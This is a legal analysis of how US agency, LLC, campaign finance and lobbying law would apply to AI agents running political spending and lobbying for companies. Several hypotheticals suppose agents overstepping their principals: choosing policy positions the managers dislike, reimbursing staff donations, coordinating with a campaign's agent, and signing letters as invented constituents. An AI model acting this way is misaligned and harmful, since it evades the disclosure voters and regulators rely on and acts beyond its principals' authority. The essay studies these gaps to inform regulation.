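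Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI systems have no intentions, so in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) they recommend judging the people who deploy such systems by objective standards such as reasonable care. Such standards would work for civil duties like filing accurate reports, but carelessness alone cannot support a senator's libel suit. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems that lack legal personhood. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal to prevent violations through "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal orders from their principals and have legal duties without being legal persons.

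Legislatures could avoid much of the difficulty by directly regulating how companies supervise their agents. If a statute required companies to keep their agents' logs and investigate complaints, a regulator could penalise companies that failed to, without having to prove what anyone knew about a particular message. The statute would still need to be narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge when it applied to political speech.

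### An LLC controlled by software

All these doctrines assume that someone can be held responsible for what the agent does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a new company with AI agents instead of employees, and notes that it may be hard to hold even that founder liable for what the agents do. Bayern has described how the founder could leave the company altogether.

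His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come largely from a contract, the operating agreement. LLC law is much more flexible than the law of ordinary corporations, which in Delaware must have human directors. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
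2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the software's equipment and any intellectual property rights that would restrict its use.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members.

The LLC is still a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The software's outputs now determine how it does these things, although the software itself has not become a legal person.

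The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not accept the fourth step. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and its statute provides for an LLC to dissolve when it has no members. He also thinks judges would find the result absurd and contrary to what legislatures intended. Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a memberless LLC continue in some situations. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. A model statute that many states have adopted allows 90 days without members, and Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Dissolution only begins a winding-up period, which can last for years.

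Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but Scherer's point about absurdity is harder to dismiss. Legislatures allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could form companies before clients needed them, and a judge need not extend that permission to a permanent business run by software. Bayern replies that a challenge would probably come late. If an LLC had bought a house and the neighbours learned eight months later that software controlled the LLC, it is not obvious how they had been wronged or who should get the house.

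He also offers ways to keep members in name only. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote no every time. Only one state would have to accept such a structure, because other states generally treat a company's internal affairs as governed by the law of the state where it was formed.

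### LoPucki's warning and the question of political rights

In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's legal analysis and warned that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. A court could seize such a company's money, but there would be nobody to imprison. American states let founders form companies anonymously, so officials often cannot tell who controls one. States also compete for company fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. Congress tried to reduce the secrecy in 2021 by making most companies tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

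LoPucki included free speech and campaign spending among the rights that software would gain, citing *Citizens United*. Bayern's argument is narrower because he defines legal personhood as the ability to do things like own property and make contracts, and treats constitutional rights as a separate matter. A state can give an entity the power to buy a house without settling whether the First Amendment protects its election advertisements.

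The Supreme Court's explanation of corporate rights counts against LoPucki's argument. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), which concerned a religious-freedom statute, Justice Alito wrote that when the law extends rights to corporations, "the purpose is to protect the rights of these people", meaning their shareholders, officers and employees. An LLC with no members or staff has no such people. It also could not easily claim the rights of its departed founder. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court treated separately incorporated organisations as having separate rights, and refused to extend the rights of American charities to their foreign affiliates.

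Bayern's other structures would complicate a rule based on membership. The company with 1,000 paid strangers is formally an association of citizens, although they share no opinion and cannot change what it does. An LLC might also pay its profits to people who have no vote. A court that looked only for human names would be easy to fool, so it would have to ask whether any people could direct or stop the company's political activity. If none could, the company could rely only on the arguments from its audience's rights and the government's duty of neutrality, and Siebecker's fear of companies without people would be most justified.

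### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny personhood to AI, as well as to animals and natural features such as bodies of water. The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the bill's aim as outlawing "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence.

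The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The owner or user who directed or employed a system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers could be liable for defects. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight". Ehrett supports the bill's direction but thinks its definition of AI could cover nearly all modern computing, and that key terms such as "proper oversight" are too vague.

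Claggett chairs the House committee responsible for the bill, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The committee held hearings in October and November 2025 but had not sent the bill to the full House as of April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

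Such a law would barely affect the delegated campaign, because the company is the legal person, its managers are human, and the agent needs no rights of its own to write advertisements or place orders. The Ohio bill's definition of an "owner" already includes a corporation that deploys an AI system. By assigning the system's assets and responsibility for its harms to that corporation, the bill would strengthen the case for treating the agent's messages as the company's own. The oversight duty might lead a cautious company to review more of what its agent publishes, but the duty covers systems that could affect "human welfare, property, or public safety", and it is doubtful whether an ordinary political advertisement does.

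The bill would matter more to a company with no human managers. Appointing software as a manager "or similar role" would have no legal effect, which might invalidate an operating agreement that hands every decision to software. But a founder could form the LLC in another state and let it run advertisements in Ohio. If an advertisement libelled a legislator, the bill would hold the software's owner or user responsible, which might be the LLC itself. The legislator could then recover only what the LLC owned, unless a court found grounds to hold the people who set it up liable.

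## Election spending by an AI agent under federal law

Campaign finance law places most of its duties on whoever pays for a message, so it can often apply to a company even if no one has determined who wrote the message. The main statute, the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, covers elections for Congress and the presidency, while state law governs state races. Suppose a trucking firm runs the delegated campaign against House members who back a certain bill, and its agent picks 20 of them. The agent spends $4 million on paid online advertisements, or $200,000 per race. It spends the other $1 million on computing to research the members and publish 200,000 unpaid social media posts, an average of $5 in computing per post.

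### Who is spending the money

The Act regulates what a "person" does. The definition in FindLaw's *Person* covers "an individual, partnership, committee, association, corporation, labor organization, and any other organization". The trucking firm is a corporation, so it is a person. Its agent is none of the things listed, so it cannot itself owe a report or break a limit. The Act still covers the spending in the example, because the firm pays for everything the agent does.

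The Act makes it unlawful for "any corporation whatever" to make a contribution or expenditure in connection with a federal election. *Citizens United* ended the ban on independent expenditures, although the words are still in the statute. The ban on contributions remains in force, and the U.S. Code extends the term to "anything of value", so the agent may not give a challenger's staff free computing or a list of likely supporters. It may give to a super PAC, which would have to report the firm as the donor.

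Political committees have heavier registration and reporting duties than other spenders. The U.S. Code defines a political committee as a "committee, club, association, or other group of persons" that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on elections. *Buckley* confined the definition to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is to elect or defeat candidates, so a trucking firm falls outside it. A company with no human managers that only bought election advertisements would have the required purpose, but its lawyers could argue that an entity without members is not a "group of persons". If they won, the company would have to report little beyond its independent expenditures.

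### The paid advertisements

An advertisement counts as an independent expenditure only if it expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat. *Buckley* gave examples such as "vote for", "defeat" and "reject", and an FEC regulation adds messages that a reasonable person could interpret only as urging a vote for or against a candidate. An ad that says "Vote out Representative Smith" qualifies, but one that says "Representative Smith voted to raise your grocery bills, so call her and complain" usually does not, even in the week before the election.

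Borderline wording causes disputes even when people write the advertisements. According to the FEC, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that the agency had wrongly dismissed a complaint against Last Best Place PAC. The complaint alleged that the committee had recorded its advertising as operating costs although at least one advertisement urged a vote for or against a candidate. An agent that tests thousands of variants could introduce such an appeal by changing a single sentence, and the firm would then have to file a report for some variants but not others.

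Congress requires separate reports for broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, even if they don't urge a vote. The rule doesn't cover the internet, so an agent told to minimize paperwork would soon settle on online attack ads that never mention voting.

For advertisements that do urge a vote, the deadlines are short. They appear in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated text of federal regulations, under *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* A company that is not a political committee must report as follows:

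- **More than $250 on one election in a calendar year:** a report for that quarter.
- **$10,000 or more, up to the 20th day before the election:** a report that reaches the FEC by the end of the second day after the advertisement appears, and another for each further $10,000.
- **$1,000 or more after that, until 24 hours before election day:** a report by the end of the next day, and another for each further $1,000.

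If every advertisement urged a vote for or against a candidate and the agent spent each race's $200,000 in small amounts before the last 20 days, the firm could owe 20 of the rapid reports per race, or 400 in all. Filing them would be tedious for a person but easy for software that already records each purchase. Each report must list the payee, amount, date, and purpose, and the candidate the advertisement supports or opposes.

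The report must also contain a "certification under penalty of perjury" stating whether the spender coordinated with a candidate or party. In the delegated campaign, a manager who signs it may never have seen the agent's conversations with candidates' campaigns, so he cannot honestly sign without checking what the agent said or having someone check. The Act doesn't require anyone at the firm to read the advertisements, so this signature may be its most useful check on delegation. A company with no human managers would have no signer who could be prosecuted for lying.

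Voters learn who paid for an advertisement from its disclaimer. The Act requires one on public communications that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, ask for contributions, or come from a political committee, according to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022). The firm's "vote out" advertisements would have to give its name and a street address, telephone number or web address, and state that no candidate authorised them. If the full notice would fill more than a quarter of an advertisement, the firm may use a shorter one that leads to the rest. Federal law requires no disclaimer on the firm's online attacks that do not urge a vote.

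### The unpaid posts

The disclaimer rule depends on the term "public communication", which covers broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and similar media. It covers online content only if that content is "placed or promoted for a fee on another person's website", device, application or advertising platform, and the eCFR's *Public communication* still had this wording in August 2026. The words "or promoted" cover payments to a platform to give a message wider circulation or more prominence. They were added by a change that was due to take effect in March 2024, according to the law-firm briefing *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries*.

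The firm's $1 million goes to a computing provider, not to the social media platforms, so its posts are not public communications and need no disclaimer, even if they say "vote out Representative Smith." A voter could read hundreds of these posts without learning that a trucking firm paid for the software that produced them. The posts might count as public communications if the agent bought platform subscriptions that make an account's posts rank higher, since those payments arguably buy prominence.

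The FEC's original rule excluded the whole internet. After a court rejected that, the FEC extended the rule in *Internet Communications* (2006) to paid advertising on other people's websites and left everything else exempt. It wanted to regulate political committees' online messages "without impeding individual citizens from using the Internet to speak freely", and one of its examples was a person who pays for Wi-Fi at an internet café to write a blog post. It did not design the exemption for companies like this one. At the time, 200,000 posts would have required a large paid staff, which few companies would have found worthwhile.

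Spending on posts that need no disclaimer may still have to be reported, because the definition of an independent expenditure does not require a public communication. The FEC exempts online activity by unpaid individuals and by some companies that are owned by individuals and mainly publish online. A trucking firm fits neither exemption, so its computing costs for posts that urge a vote are probably reportable. At $5 a post, the firm would pass the $250 threshold with its 51st such post about a race and reach $10,000 with its 2,000th. In the last weeks before the election, 200 posts would trigger a next-day report. But the same computing is also used for research and for posts that don't urge a vote, and no FEC rule explains how to divide the cost. A firm that counted only the cost of generating the text might report a few cents per post instead of $5.

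For a company that is not a political committee and keeps away from campaigns, federal law gives these results:

| Message about a House member | Report to the FEC | Notice of who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online advertisement urging a vote | Yes, above $250 per election | Yes |
| Paid online advertisement attacking her record | No | No |
| Unpaid post urging a vote | Probably, above $250 per election | No |
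| Unpaid post attacking her record | No | No |

A human consultant could use the same gaps, but an agent makes unpaid posts cheap enough to replace some paid advertising, so voters can see more of a campaign without learning anything about its sponsor. Email has a similar gap. A political committee must put a disclaimer on its emails once it sends more than 500 "substantially similar" ones, but the rule does not apply to a trucking firm, and even a committee might avoid it by having an agent write each email from scratch.

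### Contact with a campaign

Coordinating the advertisements with a challenger would make them an illegal corporate contribution, even after *NRSC*. Under the eCFR's *What is a "coordinated communication"?*, an advertisement is coordinated if an outsider pays for it and it meets one content test and one conduct test. The content test covers express advocacy, but also any public communication that names a House or Senate candidate and reaches the candidate's district or state within 90 days of an election. So an online attack on a member's record, which the firm could run in October without filing a report, is illegal if the agent coordinated it with her opponent.

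Conduct that counts toward coordination includes a campaign requesting or suggesting the advertisement, taking part in decisions about its content or audience, or having a "substantial discussion" with the payer. A discussion is substantial if it conveys information about the campaign's "plans, projects, activities, or needs" that matters to the advertisement. The rule applies "whether or not there is agreement or formal collaboration", so the FEC would not have to show an agreement between two pieces of software.

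It is less clear whose conduct counts. The regulation refers to discussions with the payer or the payer's "employees or agents", and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* limit "agent" to "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied". Software is not a person under the Act, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. The FEC reviewed the definition in 2005 and decided to keep it without adding apparent authority.

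Suppose the firm's AI agent emails a challenger's office to ask where help would be most useful. The campaign's AI agent replies that it cannot afford to advertise about hospital closures in the north of the district, and the firm's agent buys exactly those advertisements. The firm could argue that none of its employees or legal agents discussed anything and that no person there learned of the campaign's needs. The better reading is that the firm itself held the discussion through its software and received the information when its system did. Otherwise any company could coordinate freely by automating its email. But the FEC has not ruled on the point, and a court might hesitate to punish a firm for conduct the regulation does not plainly describe.

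The campaign would have a somewhat better defence if it had forbidden its software to discuss strategy. If a court treated the software like a human agent, the campaign could argue that the software lacked actual authority. If the court treated it as an instrument, the campaign would have to explain why its own system sent the information. Both sides can easily avoid the problem, because the regulation lets a campaign answer questions about a candidate's positions on legislation. The firm could allow its agent to ask about the bill and block all other contact.

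An agent can also learn a great deal without contacting a campaign. Most of the conduct tests do not apply to information from a publicly available source, and the FEC has said that a request on a public web page is not a "request or suggestion" to a particular spender. Campaigns therefore post the messages they want outside groups to use, often in a red box on their websites. An agent could check every campaign's site each hour and change its advertisements to match. This is mostly lawful when people do it, even though it looks much like coordination to an ordinary observer, and the rule does not treat software differently.

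### A shared vendor

The firm and the challenger might also rent agents from the same company. Sharing a vendor amounts to coordination under the regulation only if three things are true:

1. The payer hires the vendor to create, produce or distribute the advertisement.
2. The vendor has provided certain services, such as choosing audiences or developing content, to a candidate in the race or a party within the previous 120 days.
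3. The vendor uses or passes on non-public information about the campaign's plans or needs, or information from its work for the campaign, and that information matters to the advertisement.

An AI developer that sells the same model to both sides might meet the first two conditions, although it could argue that it supplies a general tool and its customers do the political work. It would not meet the third if it kept the two sides' data separate. Two copies of a model may produce the same line of attack from the same news, and that alone is not coordination. The risk is greater when a political consultancy's agents share memory across clients. An agent could retrieve the challenger's private polling while planning the firm's advertisements, perhaps without anyone at the consultancy noticing.

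Vendors can protect themselves with a firewall, but the regulation describes one that stops information from passing between "employees or consultants" and requires a written policy. Separate databases would block information better than a memo to staff. A careful vendor would have both, because the protection lapses if specific evidence shows that the information got through anyway. In that case, the firm would have made an illegal contribution, but the challenger would have accepted one only if the campaign had also made a request, joined in decisions or held a substantial discussion.

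### Coordinated posts and the cost of computing

Unpaid posts cannot be coordinated communications because they are not public communications. The FEC relied on this limit when it let members of Congress appear in Pray.com's online content, according to the law-firm newsletter *FEC OKs Members of Congress Appearing in Online Commercial Content*. But a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also treats other coordinated spending as a contribution. The firm's $1 million of computing might fall under that rule even though the posts do not.

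The leading case on this problem concerned Correct the Record, a super PAC that openly worked with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleged that the super PAC had spent close to $6 million in coordination with the campaign on expenses such as salaries, polls, travel and an online team that confronted Clinton's critics. Correct the Record said all of this spending was exempt because the group bought no advertising. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but the four sitting commissioners split two to two and then closed the case.

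The federal appeals court in Washington held the dismissal unlawful. Judge Pillard's opinion in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission* (2024) accepted that unpaid posts are exempt but held that spending "only tangentially related to an eventual internet message or post" is not. A poll, for example, does not become exempt just because someone later puts the results online. Pillard wrote, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Clinton Campaign Case to Prompt Review of Disclosure Exemption*, that the opposing view would let a committee conceal rent and internet bills by spending a fraction of its time tweeting.

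If the firm's agent coordinated its posts with the challenger, this reasoning would exempt only part of the $1 million. Generating the text resembles producing a video to be posted for free, a cost that even the Campaign Legal Center apparently agreed was exempt. Choosing which races to enter and modelling voters' opinions look more like the poll. General computing capacity is harder to classify, but Pillard noted the FEC's 2006 statement that a political committee's purchase of computers for online campaigning is still an expenditure.

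Lee Goodman, a former FEC chair, disagrees. He told The Hill, in *Court rebukes FEC for failing to investigate 'extreme example' of coordination*, that he hoped the agency would exempt all the inputs to an online message, including staff time and software. His rule would be easier to apply and would spare small groups from dividing up their overheads. But it would also let a company pay for most of a candidate's online campaign, because with AI agents the software may do nearly all the work. That drawback seems to outweigh the benefit of a simpler rule.

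The litigation has not produced a clear boundary. According to the FEC, the agency dismissed the complaint again after the case returned to it. In January 2025 a trial judge refused to declare that the FEC had failed to comply with the court's order (FEC, *District Court issues Memorandum Opinion and Order in Campaign Legal Center*, 2025). The Campaign Legal Center appealed the next month, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025).

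### Foreign models and foreign operators

Foreign nationals may not spend money on federal, state or local elections. The term covers foreign governments, political parties and companies, as well as individuals who are neither US nationals nor permanent residents. An FEC regulation also forbids foreign nationals to "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in the decision-making process" of a company about its election spending. In 2019 the FEC enforced the rule against American Pacific International Capital, a California company owned by Chinese citizens. The company paid a $550,000 penalty because foreign directors had taken part in its decision to give $1.3 million to a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush.

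A model has no nationality in law, so it is not a foreign national even if a Chinese company trained it. The legal question is whether the people who developed it took part in the spending decision. If the trucking firm downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer does not know that the campaign exists. Training may have given the model political leanings, but calling that participation would stretch the word, because the developer influenced every user's decisions in the same general way. If the developer trained the model to favour certain American candidates, that could be indirect participation, although the FEC would struggle to prove it from the model's behaviour.

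A foreign company that operates the agent as a service is closer to the decision. If it only supplies computing, it resembles a foreign-owned printer. If its staff write hidden instructions about which candidates to attack, or adjust the agent's targeting during the campaign, they are participating in the decision in the ordinary sense of the word. The trucking firm might not know that this is happening, so a cautious firm would insist on a contract that bars the operator from changing the agent's political instructions.

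The most likely violation is that an engineer on a temporary work visa writes the criteria the agent uses to select races. Many American companies employ such engineers, and company lawyers know to keep them out of meetings where executives choose candidates. But if an agent makes the selection, there may be no meeting, and the engineer who configures the software may come closer than anyone else to making the choice.

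The ban on foreign nationals taking part in decisions about election spending could fail entirely for a company with no human managers. A foreign founder might form an LLC in the United States, give its software a political goal and withdraw. Setting that goal would arguably count as indirect participation, and putting foreign money into the LLC for elections would be illegal. But if the software decided on its own, years later, to spend money on elections that the LLC had earned in the United States, no foreign national would have taken part in the decision.

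### Straw donors and hidden donors

The Act provides that "no person shall make a contribution in the name of another person". People usually break this rule by reimbursing friends or employees for donations, either to get around the contribution limits or to hide where the money came from. An agent with a payment account and a broad goal could do the same. Because the firm may not give to a candidate, the agent might offer staff bonuses that match their donations. The firm would then have made an illegal corporate contribution as well as a straw donation. The rule also covers gifts to super PACs, so the agent could not lawfully set up a shell company just to give the firm's money under another name.

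The FEC can seek civil penalties without proving that anyone knew about a violation. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison if the violations total $25,000 or more in a year. When an agent acts alone, it is hard to attribute knowledge to the company, but this protects the company mainly from prosecution. It can still owe a large civil penalty if the agent misses 400 reports. A manager who learns of the reimbursed donations and lets them continue risks prosecution.

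The firm can lawfully hide its role by giving the money to a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls such nonprofits "dark money" groups. The nonprofit can buy advertisements itself or pass the money to a super PAC, whose reports will name the nonprofit. An agent could find a suitable group and send the money in minutes.

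The law on disclosing nonprofits' donors has become somewhat stricter. The FEC used to require a group to name a donor only if the donor gave to further the particular expenditure being reported. In *CREW v. FEC* (2018), a federal court struck down that rule as narrower than the statute, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. The FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees* confirms the change. Groups must now name those who gave more than $200 for the purpose of influencing federal elections, but they still don't have to name donors who give for general purposes. AI agents may make it harder to sustain a claim that a gift was for general purposes. Executives can agree on a gift's real purpose in conversation and leave no written record, whereas an agent's log might show that it chose the nonprofit to defeat Representative Smith. An investigator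 would still need a reason to demand the log.

### An AI-run news site

The press exemption could free much of the campaign from the Act. The definition of an expenditure excludes any "news story, commentary, or editorial" that a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or other periodical distributes, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The FEC applies the exemption to online publications too. A qualifying publication may run an article urging readers to vote against a candidate without reporting the cost, and it may even discuss the article with the candidate's opponent.

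Suppose the trucking firm's agent launches a local news site in each of the 20 districts. The firm's ownership doesn't disqualify the sites, since the exemption excludes only outlets owned by a political party, political committee or candidate. The exemption also doesn't require a person to write or edit the stories. The FEC and the courts ask whether the outlet is a press entity and whether it was acting as one when it published the material.

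*FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986) suggests how the second inquiry might go. An anti-abortion group that published a newsletter issued a "special edition" before an election, listing candidates' positions. The Supreme Court held that the special edition was not exempt. People who did not work on the regular newsletter had produced it, and the group had sent it to an audience about twenty times as large. A site that appears six weeks before the election, attacks one member of Congress and then stops publishing has the same problem.

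An AI agent could try to qualify for the press exemption by running a news site long before it used the site for politics. Regular stories about school boards and high-school football cost very little to generate, and after two years of publishing them the site would look like a newspaper with strong opinions. Regulators could try to exclude the site because it has no human editors, but the government would then be deciding who counts as the press, and established newspapers that use AI would have reason to worry. A safer approach would be to keep the exemption but require sites above a certain budget to name their owner, which is the important fact for readers.

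### Why the Constitution allows disclosure

In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for upholding disclosure rules, which make political spenders identify themselves. The rules tell voters where political money comes from, deter corruption by exposing large gifts, and give officials the records they need to enforce contribution limits. In *Citizens United*, eight justices upheld disclosure even for advertisements that did not urge a vote. Justice Kennedy wrote that transparency lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Justice Thomas was the only justice to dissent on disclosure, citing donors who were threatened and harassed after a California ballot campaign.

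*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* made disclosure rules somewhat harder to defend. California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their largest donors. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state collected this sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used it to start an investigation. Election disclosure serves a different purpose, since voters use the information themselves, and appeals courts have upheld strict election disclosure laws since *Bonta*. In *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), for example, one upheld a Rhode Island law that makes some groups list their five largest donors on their advertisements.

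Congress could therefore probably require the trucking firm to put its name on paid online attacks and on posts that its agent publishes at scale, even if the posts were fully protected speech. But a rule that applied to everyone who posts about politics would conflict with *McIntyre*'s protection for anonymous leaflets. A long notice could also leave little room for the message in a short post. A spending threshold for sponsors, say $10,000 on producing and publishing messages about a candidate, would exempt ordinary citizens and still cover the firm's $1 million.

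### The FEC and proposals for reform

The FEC has said little about AI. In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule on deceptive AI-made campaign advertisements. In September 2024 the agency declined and instead issued an interpretive rule stating that the Act's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology the offender uses. The ban only prohibits candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent's campaign in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. If the trucking firm's agent faked a recording of Representative Smith without asking for donations, the ban would not apply. The interpretive rule also does not address autonomous spending, unpaid posts or contact between agents.

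For most of 2025 and 2026, the agency could not have acted on such questions. It needs four of its six members to open an investigation, issue an advisory opinion or approve a penalty, and it has had only two since October 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that the agency lost its quorum 19 months earlier and now has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. About a third of those are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff have continued to publish reports and flag obvious errors, so the firm's filings would have appeared online, but the agency could not have penalized it for failing to file.

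Confirming two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, would restore the quorum. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026), and the full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, 2026. Even with a quorum, a four-member commission can investigate only if all four agree, and the Correct the Record case shows how easily two commissioners can block the others. All four would be unlikely to agree on a novel theory about software agents. Prosecutors can bring criminal cases without the FEC, but they would have to prove that someone acted knowingly and willfully.

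Reformers mostly want to fix older problems, but some of their proposals would also cover agents. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026), the reform group Issue One asks Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before election day and to apply the same rules to digital advertisements as to television. The second change would extend those rules to paid online attacks that do not urge a vote, which are not now covered. It would not affect the 200,000 posts unless Congress also changed the definition that depends on a placement fee.

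In *The Politics of AI* (Bauer, 2026), Bob Bauer, who was White House counsel under President Obama, argues that most campaign finance law has failed but that Congress has more freedom to restrict government contractors, which include the large AI developers. Federal law has forbidden contractors to make political contributions since 1940. Bauer calls this ban "astonishingly weak", partly because corporations in general already may not give to candidates. He proposes a stronger ban, aimed at AI companies, and thinks the Supreme Court would probably uphold it. *Wagner v. FEC* (2015) gives him some support. All eleven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the existing ban for individual contractors, citing a long record of corruption in government contracting. But they ruled only on contributions, so a ban on contractors' independent expenditures would still have to overcome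 *Citizens United*.

Bauer's approach applies only to government contractors, so it would cover the ordinary political spending of an AI developer with a government contract but not that of a trucking firm that works only for private customers. If the trucking firm hauls freight for the army, however, the existing ban on contractor contributions already prohibits it from giving to super PACs. In 2017 a Massachusetts construction company paid a $34,000 penalty for violating that ban. An AI agent that chose a super PAC without checking the firm's contracts could easily commit the same violation.

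Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, included a ban on AI-generated political media in his plan for regulating AI, according to The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book*. The ban would cover messages that an AI drafts and a person reviews, as well as the campaign delegated to an agent. After *Kohls*, courts would be very unlikely to uphold it when a person had chosen to publish the result. Congress could address the trucking firm's case more effectively by requiring the firm to report what it pays to produce and spread election messages, whether or not a platform charges for posting them.

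## Lobbying by an AI agent

Federal lobbying registration rules cover people, so if a company's AI agent sends a tailored letter to every office in Congress, the public may never learn of the campaign unless someone at the company also does a fair amount of lobbying. Congress could write a stricter rule, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that Congress may require paid lobbyists to identify themselves.

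### The right to petition and its limits

The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", which covers paid lobbying and lobbying by businesses. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a man who had written to President Reagan to oppose a candidate for US attorney claimed complete immunity from the candidate's libel suit. The Supreme Court rejected this claim, holding that petitions get no more protection from libel law than other speech. A company can therefore be sued if its AI agent libels a rival in a letter to a senator.

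The government may also ask who is petitioning. *United States v. Harriss* (1954) concerned a 1946 statute that required lobbyists to register with Congress and report their finances. Prosecutors accused several people with an interest in farm prices of paying others to lobby members of Congress and of organising a letter-writing campaign. The Court upheld the statute five to three, after narrowing it to "direct communication with members of Congress", which included pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that legislators cannot judge the pressures on them without knowing "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought the statute so vague that it threatened lawful petitioning, and that people should be free to press "their selfish interests" on Congress.

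A third rule protects businesses from antitrust suits over their lobbying. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), 41 Pennsylvania truckers and their trade association sued 24 railroads and a public relations firm. The railroads had paid for a campaign for stricter laws on heavy trucks, and the firm had made its material look like the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. The Court held that antitrust law does not forbid trying to persuade the government, even if the aim is to ruin a competitor and the campaign disguises its source. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the rule, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, covers lobbying of executive officials. The doctrine has an exception for sham petitioning, which could apply to an AI agent that filed thousands of baseless objections to a rival's permits purely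 to delay them.

In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), college teachers outside the faculty union objected that administrators would discuss policy only with the union's representatives. The Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to make policymakers listen or respond. A congressional office may therefore filter out automated mail. Federal agencies have less freedom when they write regulations, because administrative law requires them to consider the comments they receive and respond to the significant ones.

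### Whether the petition is the company's

Suppose a trucking firm tells its agent to defeat a bill on drivers' hours, and the agent writes letters that no employee reads. It is doubtful that the arguments in those letters express anyone's views. The firm has a better claim under the right to petition, because a petition is a request for government action, and people at the firm chose the request. Citizens sign petitions that others drafted, and companies petition through lawyers whose submissions the executives may never read.

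That claim weakens if the managers tell the agent only to "protect our interests in Washington". The agent would then choose which bills to oppose and what to ask for instead. It might judge a fuel tax to be a worthwhile trade and endorse it even though the managers dislike it. A court could hardly call that request the managers' own, although the firm would probably still face the political consequences.

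When an agent sends a legislator letters in other people's names, or signs as an invented constituent, the legislator does not know that the request comes from the firm. In *Noerr*, the Supreme Court tolerated a similar disguise, but it was interpreting an antitrust statute and did not recognise a constitutional right to use false names. In *Harriss*, Chief Justice Warren described special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal" as the harm that disclosure should prevent.

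A company with no human managers would have to defend its letters by their value to the people who read them. That argument is weaker for lobbying than for political advertising, because if Congress refused automated letters from such companies, it would be deciding what it wanted to hear as the audience. A member who disagreed could still invite the company to write.

### The terms of the Lobbying Disclosure Act

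The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced the statute in *Harriss*. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines "lobbyist", the Act's central term, as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. The definition excludes anyone whose lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of the time they spend working for that client over a three-month period.

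The Act uses a broader term, "person or entity", to include corporations, so "individual" almost certainly means a human being. A federal appeals court read the same word that way in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), when Stephen Thaler tried to patent inventions naming an AI system as the inventor. On that reading, an agent cannot be a lobbyist, regardless of how many officials it writes to.

An AI agent can probably make a lobbying contact, because the legal definition does not require the sender to be human. The term covers any oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf about legislation, regulations, federal programmes or Senate-confirmed appointments. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior executive officials.

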